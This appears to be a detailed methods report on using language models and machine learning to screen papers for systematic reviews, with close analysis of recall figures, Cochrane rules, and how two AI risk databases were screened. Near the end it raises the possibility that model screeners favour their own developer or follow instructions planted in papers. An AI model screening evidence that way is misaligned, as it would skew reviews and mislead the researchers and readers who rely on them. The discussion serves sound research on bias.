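Here TP is the number of relevant records the screener accepted, FN the number of relevant records it rejected, FP the number of irrelevant records it accepted, and TN the number of irrelevant records it rejected. A score of 1 means every decision was right, 0 means the screener did no better than chance, and −1 means every decision was wrong.

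The older and newer models differed little in MCC. Averaged over the reviews in the sample, it was 0.347 for the older models and 0.365 for the newer ones. When the team pooled all the papers, which gave larger reviews more weight, the order reversed, with 0.433 for the older models and 0.412 for the newer ones. The two newer models that ran on the full set showed the same pattern.

Screeners with the same MCC can also differ greatly in recall. The earlier screener, which found 19 of the 20 relevant records among 1,000 and wrongly selected 81 others, has a recall of 95% and an MCC of 0.40. A stricter screener that found only eight of the 20 and wrongly selected 11 others would also have an MCC of 0.40, but its recall would be 40%.

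The table lists the models by recall on the pooled sample.

| Model | Generation | Recall | Precision | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Older | 64% | 51% | 0.44 |
| GPT-4.1 | Older | 61% | 51% | 0.43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Older | 58% | 56% | 0.45 |
| o3-mini | Older | 50% | 60% | 0.44 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Newer | 48% | 57% | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Older | 44% | 61% | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Newer | 44% | 61% | 0.42 |
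| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Older | 42% | 59% | 0.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Newer | 42% | 62% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Older | 41% | 69% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.5 | Newer | 41% | 60% | 0.39 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | Newer | 40% | 58% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Newer | 39% | 67% | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Newer | 38% | 75% | 0.46 |
| GLM 5.1 | Newer | 33% | 71% | 0.41 |

The newer models were stricter, missing 59% of the relevant papers on average, compared with 49% for the older ones. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest MCC because it made few wrong inclusions, but it missed 62% of the relevant papers. A review team can remove a wrong inclusion when it reads the full text, but a wrong exclusion is usually final. GPT-4o would therefore have been the safer choice with this prompt.

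These figures may understate what the newer models can do, because six of the eight ran at a low reasoning setting and none were given examples. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are also no longer their developers' latest models, so results for more recent ones could differ.

The share of relevant papers missed varied more between reviews than between models. On the full set, it ranged from 18% to 85% between reviews and from 34% to 58% between models. The 85% came from a review of how companies build minimum viable products, early versions of software with just enough features to test an idea. A team therefore can't assume a model will do well on its topic because it did well on another.

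### Why a second model adds little

Huotala's team used Gwet's AC1 to measure how far the models agreed. AC1 has the same form as Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For yes-or-no decisions, chance agreement is 2*s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the average share of records that the two screeners include. This keeps AC1 from falling close to zero, as kappa can, when nearly all the decisions are the same.

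AC1 can also mislead when few records are relevant. The two reviewers in the earlier example, who each rejected half the papers that the other chose, had a kappa of 0.49 but would have an AC1 of 0.98. Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) report a real case in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*. For a review of generative AI in computer science teaching, they trained a small model, LFM2.5-1.2B, on 315 labelled abstracts and ran it on 8,277 others. It found 31 of the 34 relevant papers but also accepted about 1,120 irrelevant ones. Its AC1 with the human decisions was 0.843, and its kappa was 0.045.

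In SESR-Eval, the mean AC1 between pairs of models was 0.830 on the sample and 0.864 on the full set. These figures cover nine models, only two of which are newer. If a typical model accepted about 17% of the sample, an AC1 of 0.830 means a typical pair agreed on about 88% of the records.

This is much more agreement than independent errors would produce. The models were right about 82% of the time. If their errors were independent, two of them would agree on 0.82² + 0.18², or 70%, of the records. Since exactly one model is wrong on each disputed record, the actual number of shared errors follows from simple arithmetic:

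- The pair disagrees on 12% of the records, so each model is alone in its error on about 6%.
- Each model is wrong on 18% in total, so both are wrong on the remaining 12%.
- About two thirds of each model's errors are therefore shared with the other.

A person who reviewed only the records on which the models disagreed would see just half of those that at least one model got wrong. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, which would make every model look wrong.

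Huotala and colleagues use Condorcet's jury theorem to explain the problem. According to the theorem, a majority vote becomes more accurate as voters are added if each voter is right more than half the time and decides independently. Two models cannot form a majority when they disagree, and models trained on much of the same text are not independent. Using models from different developers does not guarantee independence. The two models with the highest agreement (0.921), DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus, come from different companies.

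A team can still raise recall by keeping every paper that either model accepts, but this also lets in more irrelevant ones. In an earlier test that Huotala's team cites, this rule reached 99% recall, but the best single model reached 98%. Mäntylä's team recommends running several models because their disagreements show where the criteria are unclear.

### Causes of error

Mäntylä's team studied why models and people disagree by sorting their disagreements by cause in six software engineering reviews, with 1,044 papers in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini screened all six reviews, and Claude Haiku 4.5 also screened one. The table sums the counts across the six reviews, and these sums differ slightly from totals given elsewhere in the paper.

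| Cause | Relevant papers excluded | Irrelevant papers included |
|---|---|---|
| The model inferred the wrong topic | 14 | 22 |
| It read a term too narrowly or too broadly | 12 | 7 |
| The abstract left out necessary information | 10 | 3 |
| It misjudged whether the topic was central to the paper | 5 | 18 |
| It combined the criteria wrongly | 4 | 0 |
| It gave a keyword too much weight | 0 | 8 |

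Ambiguous terms led models to exclude some studies wrongly and include others wrongly. One model excluded a study at Volvo Trucks because it did not classify the company as part of the software industry, while the researcher included any company that develops software. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated almost any claim of relevance to industry as proof that a study had taken place in industry. If the team had kept every paper that either Gemini or GPT-4.1 mini accepted in that review, it would have kept 228 of 445 papers, compared with the 33 that the researcher chose.

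When models gave too much weight to keywords, they included irrelevant papers but lost no relevant ones. For instance, a model accepted a paper on diabetes for a review of women's participation in open-source projects, because the paper mentioned participation and open-source software for insulin delivery. Such errors add reading time, but a person can correct them later.

Misjudging a paper's topic is the most worrying cause of screening errors for AI risk reviews. In a review of AI for software testing, both models accepted papers on testing AI, although the criteria distinguished these from papers on using AI to test software. Gemini also mistook a relevant paper for one on testing AI and rejected it. An AI risk review has to separate papers on the safety of AI systems from papers on using AI to make roads or factories safer, and the two kinds share most of their vocabulary.

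The human reviewers made mistakes too, overlooking four relevant papers that they accepted after seeing a model's reasons. The researchers acknowledge that only one person screened two of the six reviews, so some of the other disagreements may come from that person's judgement.

### Near-complete recall in medicine

Tests in medicine have produced much better results. The otto-SR project built a system of language models that screens papers, extracts data and assesses the risk of bias. Its preprint, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, reports a test on 32,357 records from five reviews. The system found 96.7% of the relevant records and rejected 97.9% of the irrelevant ones, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for graduate-level researchers. It used GPT-4.1 for screening, according to the University of British Columbia's wiki.

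The project then reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews. Cao's 2026 conference abstract of the same title reports that the system processed all 146,276 records in two days. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. People checked every discrepancy. Some of the 50 extra studies may have appeared after the original searches, so Cochrane's reviewers did not necessarily miss all 50.

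The evidence that otto-SR outperforms human reviewers is less convincing than the evidence for its own recall. The human reviewers in the otto-SR test found 81.7% of the relevant studies, while Gartlehner's pairs of reviewers found 97.5% from abstracts. Different tasks may explain part of the difference, since otto-SR's reference standard was the list of studies left after full-text screening. Still, the system might have shown little or no advantage over better-performing reviewers.

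*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* covers 23 Cochrane reviews and six models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. On a development set of 800 records, the best model and prompt found every relevant paper, while the best human researcher found 77.5%. On the full search results of 119,695 records, one combination of models also found every relevant paper and cut the screening work by 42%. That was the best of many combinations, so a team that had to choose one in advance might do worse.

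Two other studies used prompts tuned to each review. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* tested its prompts on a living review, and the model found all the studies the review finally included, with about 80% less work. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* used five reviews, and recall was 90% to 100% with Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but 77% to 89% with Qwen 2.5.

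Other medical results are much weaker. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 1*, a scoping review from October 2026, cites one test in which GPT-4 found only 42% of the relevant papers. In another, on about 22,700 records, recall ranged from 81% to 97%, and the worst configuration wrongly accepted 10,279 records. Huotala's team cites a 2026 test of GPT-5.1 on 1,000 abstracts from Cochrane reviews, where recall ranged from 32% to 72%. The scoping review and Huotala's team both found that results vary more between reviews than between models.

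Perfect recall is also weak evidence when a test contains few relevant papers. If a model finds all 20 relevant papers in a review, its true recall could still be as low as 86% at 95% confidence. *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) gives an example from a review of methods for automating reviews. The researchers labelled 2,000 of 42,981 records by hand, including 52 relevant ones, and used part of the labelled set to choose a combination of open-weight models with perfect recall. This combination rejected 36,816 of the other records, and the researchers confirmed 1,767 relevant papers among those it accepted.

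When Zabaleta and Lin checked a random 500 of the rejected records, they found two relevant ones. That is an error rate of 0.4%, which implies about 147 missed papers across all the rejected records. Recall on the new records would be about 92%, but because the sample contained only two errors, the true figure could be anywhere from about 77% to 99%.

### Why the results differ so much

The choice of model cannot explain most of the gap. GPT-4.1 found 63% of the relevant papers in the full SESR-Eval set, while otto-SR reported 96.7% with the same model. GPT-4o found 66% in SESR-Eval but, according to Moghaddam and Alipour, found every included study in the living review.

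One reason is that the tests count different papers as relevant. The living review and otto-SR counted the studies that remained after full-text screening. SESR-Eval mostly counts the papers that reviewers kept after screening titles and abstracts, including those kept only because the abstract was unclear. In Wang's medical reviews, about 180 of every 1,000 records went on to full-text screening and 55 made the final list. A model that accepted all 55 final studies and 35 of the other 125 would have a recall of 100% by the first standard and 50% by the second.

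Mistaken human labels can also lower the scores. Reviewers accepted a surprisingly high proportion of records in some of the SESR-Eval reviews, including every record in two of them and 86% in the review of minimum viable products. Huotala and colleagues acknowledge that some decisions may have drawn on more than the title and abstract. But they do not think mistaken labels explain most of the errors, because models also did only moderately well in Mäntylä's study, for which researchers screened new papers.

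Medical researchers sometimes adjust a model's recall for mistakes in the original screening decisions. In a study of two psychiatric reviews, GPT-4 had a recall of 81% and 88% against those decisions. The study also reports an adjusted recall of 96%, which leaves out GPT-4's exclusions that the researchers considered justified. Such adjustments can correct real mistakes, but they tend to favour the model unless the person making the corrections doesn't know what the model decided.

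Prompts are another likely cause. Most of the medical studies with the best results revised their prompts until recall was high, while Huotala's team used one general prompt for all 24 reviews. Zabaleta and Lin tested how prompts affected 22 models' F2, a score that combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight. Telling the model to check the inclusion criteria raised the average F2 by 17% over a generic question, and telling it to check the exclusion criteria as well raised it by 28.8%. Adding sample decisions did not help on average.

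A prompt can also make a model more or less strict about which papers it accepts. Zabaleta and Lin adjusted strictness by combining several models under different voting rules instead. When the combination found every relevant paper in their test set, 27.5% of the papers it accepted were relevant. When they let it miss 5% of the relevant papers, that share rose to 45%. The SESR-Eval models were much stricter, and a prompt telling them to keep doubtful papers might have recovered some of the relevant ones they missed.

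Clearer criteria help, but rewriting them after a review has finished seems to have only a small effect. Huotala's team rewrote the criteria of seven reviews with poor results. They spelled out abbreviations, split long rules, removed negations and dropped conditions that nobody could check from an abstract, such as the year of publication. Average recall rose from 12% to 17%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro accounted for nearly half of the gain. In the review of minimum viable products, agreement between the models rose from 0.14 to 0.75 on one rewritten criterion but fell from 0.74 to 0.13 on another.

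Written criteria may leave out too much of what the reviewers know. A trial of a named drug in adults with diabetes is easy to define, but what counts as "participation" in a software project depends on what the reviewers have agreed. AI risk criteria are probably closer to the software example. None of these studies varied prompts, criteria and labels on the same records, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the gap. For an AI risk review, the software engineering results are probably the safer guide until the team has tested a model on its own records.

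### What Cochrane and its partners require

*Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out joint rules issued in October 2025 by four organisations that publish systematic reviews: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence and JBI, an Australian organisation for evidence-based health care. Review authors may use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. People must oversee the AI, and the authors remain responsible for everything in the review, including the decision to use AI.

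Authors must also report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible. The report should cover:

- the name and version of the tool and the date of use
- its purpose and the parts of the review that it affected
- evidence that it is sound and suits this particular review
- any interests that the authors have in the tool, and who funded it
- its limitations, possible biases and their likely effect

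Authors should publish their prompts, outputs and code where practical. The statement sets no minimum recall. Instead, authors should consider who will use the review and how much harm an error could do.

The rules follow the Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE) recommendations, which also cover software developers, publishers and researchers who study review methods. Under RAISE, developers should publish their evaluations and state their tools' weaknesses. The recommendations change over time, and the four organisations tell authors to use the latest version. Version 2 dates from June 2025, and version 2.1 was in development when the organisations wrote their statement. In August 2026, Wang-Silvanto and colleagues cited RAISE guidance from November 2025 that also recommends continuous monitoring and regular updates of AI systems.

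Cochrane's group for rapid reviews, which simplify some steps to save time, gives more specific guidance. In *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues (2025) say that review authors should not fully automate any step. They encourage using a model to recheck the papers that a single human reviewer has rejected, with a person making the final decision. The model can then recover papers without the risk of losing any. A team that lets a model reject records without a human check would break the group's rules, however high the model's measured recall.

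The hardest requirement to meet is evidence that a tool works for the particular review. A team can start using a language-model screener without labelled records, but it needs them to measure the model's recall. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%, the team would need the model to find all of 59 randomly chosen relevant papers. In a search like Swab's on AI ethics, where 0.2% of the records were relevant, the team would have to label about 30,000 random records to find that many, but the search returned only 18,663. The team could instead check a random sample of the model's rejections with the hypergeometric test. If the model had found 36 relevant papers, the team would have to read more than three quarters of the rejected records and find no relevant ones to meet the same standard.

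## How two AI risk databases were screened

Two databases of research on AI risk show how these screening methods work outside medicine. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used ASReview to build the AI Risk Repository, a collection of published lists of AI risks. Researchers at the University of Cambridge used volunteers and a neural network to build TERRA, a bibliography of research on existential risk. Both teams published enough detail for readers to trace most of the records. More recently, two reviews of language-model safety used language models for screening.

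### The Repository's search

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) looked for frameworks, taxonomies and other documents that divide AI risks into categories. They wanted to bring these categories together because authors often use one word for different risks, or different words for the same risk. "Privacy", for example, can refer to models leaking their training data or to freedom from government surveillance. The Repository now holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

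On 4 April 2024, the team searched Scopus and seven preprint servers, including arXiv. The query matched records whose title, abstract or keywords contained an AI term ("AI", "AGI" or their full forms), one of the words "framework", "taxonomy" or "review", and one of the words "risk", "harm" or "hazard". The inconsistent vocabulary that made the Repository worth building also made its documents hard to find. For example, the query would miss a record that used "typology" instead of any of the three framework words, or "language models" instead of any of the AI terms.

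The team kept only English documents that proposed their own classification of risks and applied to more than one industry. It left out book chapters, theses and commentaries because pilot searches suggested that these would add many records but few relevant ones. After registering its protocol, the team also excluded documents about a single category of risk and documents about the sources of risk or ways to assess it. These rules kept the review manageable but require judgement. For example, whether a paper on AI surveillance covers one category of risk or several depends on how the reader defines the categories.

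The search returned 13,171 records. Citation tracking and a first round of expert suggestions produced another 4,192. After the team removed duplicates, 17,288 remained. The team screened 7,945 of them and left the other 9,343 unread under its stopping rule.

By these totals, the team read 46% of the records, but the share was lower for the database search. The stopping rule applied only to the database results, and one author screened everything that came from citations and experts. The 9,343 unread records must therefore all have come from the database search. The two reviewers who screened its 13,171 results read only about 3,800 of them between them, or 29%.

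### Four phases of screening

The two reviewers worked independently in separate ASReview projects and followed the four phases of SAFE. Each began by labelling a random 1% of the database records, or about 132, to train the model. These samples probably contained very few relevant documents. The search eventually supplied 21 of the documents in the Repository, so the two samples together, about 264 records, would have included 0.4 of them on average.

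In the second phase, the reviewers read records in the order ranked by ASReview's old default model, naive Bayes with TF-IDF. They met three of the four SAFE conditions for ending this phase. The fourth required them to have reached all four key papers on the team's list, but they had reached only three. The remaining paper was several thousand records further down the ranking.

Slattery's team blames a bug in the model. They may be right, but a working model can also rank a relevant paper very low, as happened in the software-fault review that Byrne and colleagues studied. Whatever the cause, the other three conditions did not indicate that a relevant paper was missing.

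In the third phase, the reviewers switched to a neural network that used sentence embeddings, and trained it on the labels they had already assigned. The new model showed both reviewers the missing paper within the first two records. They stopped after reading another 50 irrelevant records in a row.

This result supports the advice to switch models. SAFE requires the switch anyway, so the reviewers would have found the paper even if nobody had put it on the list. The embeddings may have helped if the paper was similar in meaning to the accepted ones but worded differently.

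However, the team noticed the problem only because it already knew the paper. If both models had ranked an unfamiliar but relevant paper low, the procedure would not have caught the error. The first model missed one of the four key papers, but four papers are too few for a useful estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the share missed runs from 1% to 81%.

In the fourth phase, the reviewers rechecked records they had labelled irrelevant. A model trained on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked records from the third phase put those most likely to be relevant first, and the reviewers stopped after 50 records without a mistake. This can catch labelling mistakes, but it didn't cover any of the 9,343 unread records. In the earlier sampling example, which used the Repository's own numbers, demonstrating 95% recall took a sample of about 5,900 unread records with no relevant ones among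 them.

One reviewer then read the 91 full texts, and a second checked 10% of them, or about nine. The two reviewers agreed on all of those, but a sample that small is consistent with a disagreement rate as high as 28%.

### Why 91% agreement shows so little

Before screening began, the two reviewers judged the same 23 randomly chosen records. They agreed on 21 (91%) and resolved their differences on the other two. The exercise was useful practice, but it is weak evidence of how well they agreed on relevant documents.

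The sample probably contained no document that belonged in the Repository. If 21 of the 13,171 database records were eligible, a sample of 23 would have about a 4% chance of including at least one. Even if 91 deserved a full reading, the chance of including at least one of those would be only about 15%. So most of the 21 agreements were probably about records that anyone would have rejected.

In each of the two disagreements, one reviewer wanted to keep a record and the other did not. If both reviewers rejected all of the remaining 21 records, they agreed on none of the records that either wanted to keep, and Cohen's kappa would be zero or slightly below. If they both accepted one of the 21 and rejected the other 20, they agreed on one of the three records that either wanted to keep. The agreement rate is 91% in both cases.

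A more informative test would use records from the top of the ranking, where relevant documents are more common, and measure agreement only on those that at least one reviewer kept. The team probably already had the data for this, because both reviewers had screened the same search results and many of the highest-ranked records must have received two independent labels.

### Where the 74 documents came from

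Most of the Repository's documents did not come from its database search.

| Source | Documents included |
|---|---|
| Database search, April 2024 | 21 |
| Tracking citations to and from those documents | 13 |
| Experts consulted before the first release | 9 |
| Recommendations, May 2024 to March 2025 | 22 |
| Recommendations, March to December 2025 | 9 |

The search and subsequent screening found 21 of the first 43 documents, or 49%. This is an estimate of search recall multiplied by screening recall, and it is probably too high because it leaves out eligible documents that all three methods missed.

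The later updates include some of those documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), from the group that maintains the Repository, lists 13 additions. Six date from 2018 to 2023, and a seventh appeared as a preprint in February 2024. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists nine more additions, including a British government paper from 2023. These eight documents already existed when the team ran its search. If the 22 documents found through citations and experts also existed then, the search and screening found 21 of at least 51 documents, or at most 41%.

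The AI ethics search that Swab examined retrieved 84% of the included studies from Scopus alone. The Repository's lower figure is not directly comparable because it also includes losses in screening, but it shows how much a review of AI risk can depend on other ways of finding documents. If the team had relied only on its database search, as a fully automated review might, the first version of the Repository would have had fewer than half of its documents.

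Screening records from citations and experts was almost as productive as screening database records, even though ranking had put the best database records first. The reviewers found 21 eligible documents among the roughly 3,800 database records they read, or one in 180. One author screened the 4,192 records from citations and experts and found 22, or one in 190.

Citation tracking favours older and better-known frameworks, and experts tend to recommend work they know. Both methods, as well as the database search, could miss a new framework by an author outside the field's usual networks.

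The two-list estimate used for pairs of reviewers could also show how many documents the search and the experts both missed, but only with a count of the documents that both found. Slattery and colleagues don't give that count because they credit each document to a single source.

### Search failures and screening failures

If the team found a document only through citations or experts, the earlier search may have missed it, the ranking may have left it among the 9,343 unread records, or a reviewer may have rejected it after reading the abstract.

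The published totals fit very different combinations of these causes. If the database results contained none of the 22 documents that came from citations and experts, search recall among the first 43 documents would be 49% and screening recall 100%. If the results contained all 22, the two figures would be reversed. Overall recall is 49% in both cases, but a weak search needs more databases and better terms, while weak screening needs more reading or clearer criteria.

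Some of the losses must have come from the search. The Repository includes 15 reports, many of them from governments, companies and research institutes that publish on their own websites. Scopus and the preprint servers hold few such documents, so a better ranking would not have helped find them.

Screening may have wrongly excluded at least one document. Coghlan and Parker's 2023 journal article, "Harm to nonhuman animals from AI: A systematic account and framework", entered the Repository in the December 2024 update. Its title alone matches all three parts of the query. If Scopus had indexed the article by April 2024, the search retrieved it and it was dropped during screening. The model may have ranked it too low, or a reviewer may have excluded it because they considered harm to animals a single category of risk.

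It is harder to tell from their titles why most of the other late additions were missed. "Ten hard problems in artificial intelligence we must get right" contains an AI term but no word for a framework or a risk, although its abstract may contain both. The team could look up each late addition in the complete list of 13,171 database records to see whether the search had found it. If it had, they could check whether a reviewer had rejected it or nobody had read it. This would take a few hours and show whether the next version needs a better search or better screening.

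### Updates by recommendation

The Repository's maintainers call it a living database, but they update it differently from a living systematic review. Experts, including those who wrote existing frameworks, suggest documents, and members of the public do so through a form on the website. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says at least one reviewer screens each suggestion and a single author then extracts and codes the risks. The group records every inclusion and exclusion in a public spreadsheet, so readers can check its decisions on the documents it considered.

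People recommended 44 documents between May 2024 and March 2025, and 22 (50%) met the criteria. They recommended another 78 between March and December 2025, but only nine (12%) met the criteria.

The acceptance rate may have fallen because few eligible documents were left to find, which would be encouraging. It may also have fallen because a wider public sent less suitable suggestions or because the reviewers became stricter. The rate measures the precision of the recommendations, not the number of eligible frameworks that nobody recommended.

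Recommendations can also arrive late. Of the nine documents in the December 2025 update, four date from 2025, four from 2024 and one from 2023. The group planned quarterly updates for 2025 but released only two, in April and December. It now says its reviews are twice-yearly, and promises to say on the website if the Repository becomes a static archive.

The team does not appear to have rerun its database search. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Slattery and colleagues date the searches to 4 April 2024 and attribute all 31 later documents to recommendations. A framework published since April 2024 could therefore enter the Repository only if someone recommended it.

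The 2026 updates extended the project without a new search for risk frameworks. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes joint work in which researchers matched more than 1,000 governance documents to categories of AI risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* presents a tool for viewing risks, incidents and governance documents side by side. The Initiative's guide to its resources covers both projects but still lists December 2025 as the Repository's latest update.

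The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page gives an older count, "more than 65 frameworks", although the December 2025 update had brought the total to 74.

The same group has since searched for documents on ways to reduce AI risks, for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* database. It screened more than 12,000 records from Scopus, arXiv and Crossref, a register of scholarly publications, and asked 104 experts, who nominated another 90 documents. It included 47 documents in total, about half of them from 2025. If risk frameworks have appeared at a similar pace, a search that ended in April 2024 would miss a large share of those that now exist.

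### TERRA's monthly search

The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA) has the opposite strengths. Its search covered only one database but ran every month. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, by Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, appeared online in December 2019 and describes TERRA's first ten months.

TERRA covers risks that could cause human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or at least about ten million deaths. AI is one of them, along with nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts. To be included, a paper must explicitly discuss such a catastrophe, so most research on present-day AI systems falls outside TERRA's scope.

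To build the query, the team started with keywords from an earlier bibliography and checked whether they retrieved its papers from Scopus. When a paper was missing, the team added terms that would find it, unless those terms were too general. The query searched titles, abstracts and keywords for phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "doomsday". It also searched reference lists for some of these phrases, which can find relevant papers whose abstracts use other words.

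The query contained no terms for AI, so it would find a paper on deceptive AI systems only if its authors mentioned a global catastrophe or cited work that did. The team searched only Scopus because no other database gave it the automatic access needed for monthly searches. The team acknowledged that Scopus omits many books and popular texts on existential risk. For AI in 2026, the omission of preprints would probably matter more.

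The number of papers the query found each year grew rapidly, while the share that people judged relevant fell. Assessors therefore had to read more papers to find each relevant one. A living review with a fixed query is likely to have the same problem if its terms become popular in other fields.

### Agreement among 51 assessors

Anyone could take part in TERRA. The web application showed assessors titles and abstracts in random order, and they marked each paper as relevant or irrelevant. They were instructed to skip a paper if they were uncertain and to include it if they were ambivalent. By 31 August 2018, 51 people had assessed 10,001 of the 12,635 papers in the database, and 19 of them had assessed at least 500 each.

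At least two people had assessed 5,961 of the papers. Of these:

- At least one person called 1,722 relevant, or 29%.
- At least two people called 628 relevant, or 11%.
- Everyone who assessed the other 4,239 called them irrelevant.

Shackelford and colleagues report 87% agreement on all 5,961 papers but only 56% on the 1,722 that anyone had called relevant. An even split counts as 50% on their scale, so people were split roughly evenly on whether these papers were relevant.

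Agreement was 87% across all papers but 56% when the 4,239 papers that everyone rejected are left out. The overall figure is higher because those papers count as 100% agreement.

Agreement was significantly higher than 56% for papers about AI and highest for biotechnology, at 74%. AI papers may have been easier to judge because their authors often discuss human extinction directly. Many of the volunteer assessors also knew the field, so they may have shared a view of which AI papers count. Agreement might be lower on AI risk in general, where the criteria do not require a global catastrophe.

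Assessors disagreed so often that the size of the bibliography depends greatly on how many of them must call a paper relevant. Requiring two would keep 628 of the 5,961 papers, while requiring only one would keep 1,722. TERRA's downloadable bibliography includes every paper that at least one assessor called relevant. The team thinks anyone using it for a systematic review should consider all of these papers, including those that most assessors rejected.

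### What TERRA's 96% recall measures

The team trained a neural network on 80% of the abstracts that people had already labelled and kept the other 20% as a test set. The network gave each paper a probability of being relevant, and the team chose three cutoffs. The last column shows how many of the 2,758 unassessed papers the network selected at each cutoff.

| Cutoff | Recall | Precision | Papers selected |
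|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 96% | 24% | 1,258 |
| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 696 |
| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 243 |

At the high-recall setting, people would have to read 46% of the new papers, and about three in four of those would be irrelevant. That setting saves less work than many rankings did in the medical simulations, but it needs no stopping rule.

The meaning of 96% depends on which papers the test counted as relevant. The team describes its labels only as "relevant" or "irrelevant" and does not explain how it labelled papers that assessors disagreed on.

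The test seems to have used a stricter standard for relevance than one person's vote, though not necessarily a rule of two votes. The published percentages fit a test set with 146 relevant papers, of which the network found 140. At least one person had called 2,313 of the 10,001 assessed papers relevant, and a fifth of those would be about 463. At least two people had called 628 papers relevant, and a fifth of those would be about 126, which is much closer to 146. The team left out papers without abstracts, which would lower both estimates by an unknown amount.

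If so, the 96% recall applies to papers that people found relatively easy to accept, which were probably easier for the network too. It does not measure how many disputed papers the network would find, and these make up much of the bibliography because one vote is enough to include a paper. With 146 relevant papers in the test, the 95% confidence interval for recall is 91% to 98%, but this covers only sampling error, not the choice of labels.

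Shackelford and colleagues also warn that the test papers may not represent new ones. The network learned from abstracts written before September 2018. AI risk researchers have since adopted many new terms, and the network would need new human labels to learn them.

TERRA depends on volunteers to assess papers. The system emails them a list of new papers that the network predicts are relevant, but no paper enters the bibliography until at least one person has assessed it. If the volunteers stopped, the monthly search could continue without adding anything to the bibliography. The published results end in August 2018, when 21% of the papers were still waiting for a first assessment. They show that TERRA could recruit assessors, but not whether it still has them or whether its bibliography is current.

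### Safety reviews with language-model screeners

In *Guardians and Offenders*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on harmful content from language models, including toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). They searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to 22 May 2025, and had 3,087 records after removing duplicates.

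GPT-4-turbo read each title and abstract and answered "Include" or "Exclude", with instructions to include a paper when uncertain. The model excluded 2,336 records and kept 751. Four of the researchers then read the full texts of those 751, rejected 379 and included 372.

Zhang's team recognised that automated screening could introduce bias and cited two safeguards: the instruction to include uncertain papers and the human check of every paper the model kept. The instruction may have raised recall, but the team did not measure its effect. The human check could not recover papers that the model had wrongly excluded, and the team reports no check of the 2,336 exclusions.

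The published figures are therefore consistent with very different levels of recall. If 1% of the excluded records were relevant, the review missed about 23 papers and its screening recall was 94%. If 10% were relevant, it missed about 234 and its recall was 61%. Both recall figures are plausible, given how much recall varied in the tests of language-model screeners. By the standards of Cochrane's rapid review group, the model should not have made these exclusions alone.

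The reviewers could have checked recall by reading a random sample of about 325 excluded records, which would have taken about five and a half hours at one record a minute. If they had found no relevant papers in the sample, a hypergeometric test would have shown 95% recall with 95% confidence. The sample can be this small because the review had already found 372 relevant papers.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on making models safe in languages with little training data, such as Hausa and Yoruba. The researchers used a language model later in the process. They searched Semantic Scholar, arXiv and OpenAlex and found about 1,500 papers, or about 1,300 after removing duplicates. A program then filtered these by year and keywords, which left 242. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 70, and the researchers included 50.

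Unlike Zhang's team, Lemofouet and colleagues report that they checked the papers Claude excluded. They say none was useful, but they do not explain how they checked. Claude excluded 172 papers, few enough for one person to reread all the abstracts in about three hours. If the team did that, its result is strong evidence that Claude excluded few, if any, useful papers. The evidence is weaker if the team looked at only a few of the papers or read Claude's reasons before judging them.

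The keyword filter removed about 1,060 papers, six times as many as Claude, and the team does not report checking any of the filter's rejections. If only 1% of them were relevant, the review lost about 11 papers at that step, more than a fifth of the number it included. The filter would have rejected relevant papers that didn't use its keywords. Claude might have recognised some of these, because its prompt contained the review's questions and criteria, but the filter had already removed them.

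## Bias when models select evidence about models

The two recent safety reviews used language models to select research about language models. In such a review, the screener may have helped to write the abstract it judges, or may come from the company whose product the paper criticises. Its choices could tilt the evidence base in four ways:

- It may prefer prose written by language models.
- It may prefer certain topics or viewpoints.
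- It may favour its own model family or the company that developed it.
- It may follow instructions that an author has planted in a paper.

A tilt of this kind removes papers of one type, and average recall can stay high while it does so.

### Preference for model-written prose

Many researchers now write or polish their abstracts with a language model. A screener may treat the resulting prose as a sign of quality, or favor it because the wording is familiar. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites a study in which models gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, whoever had written it.

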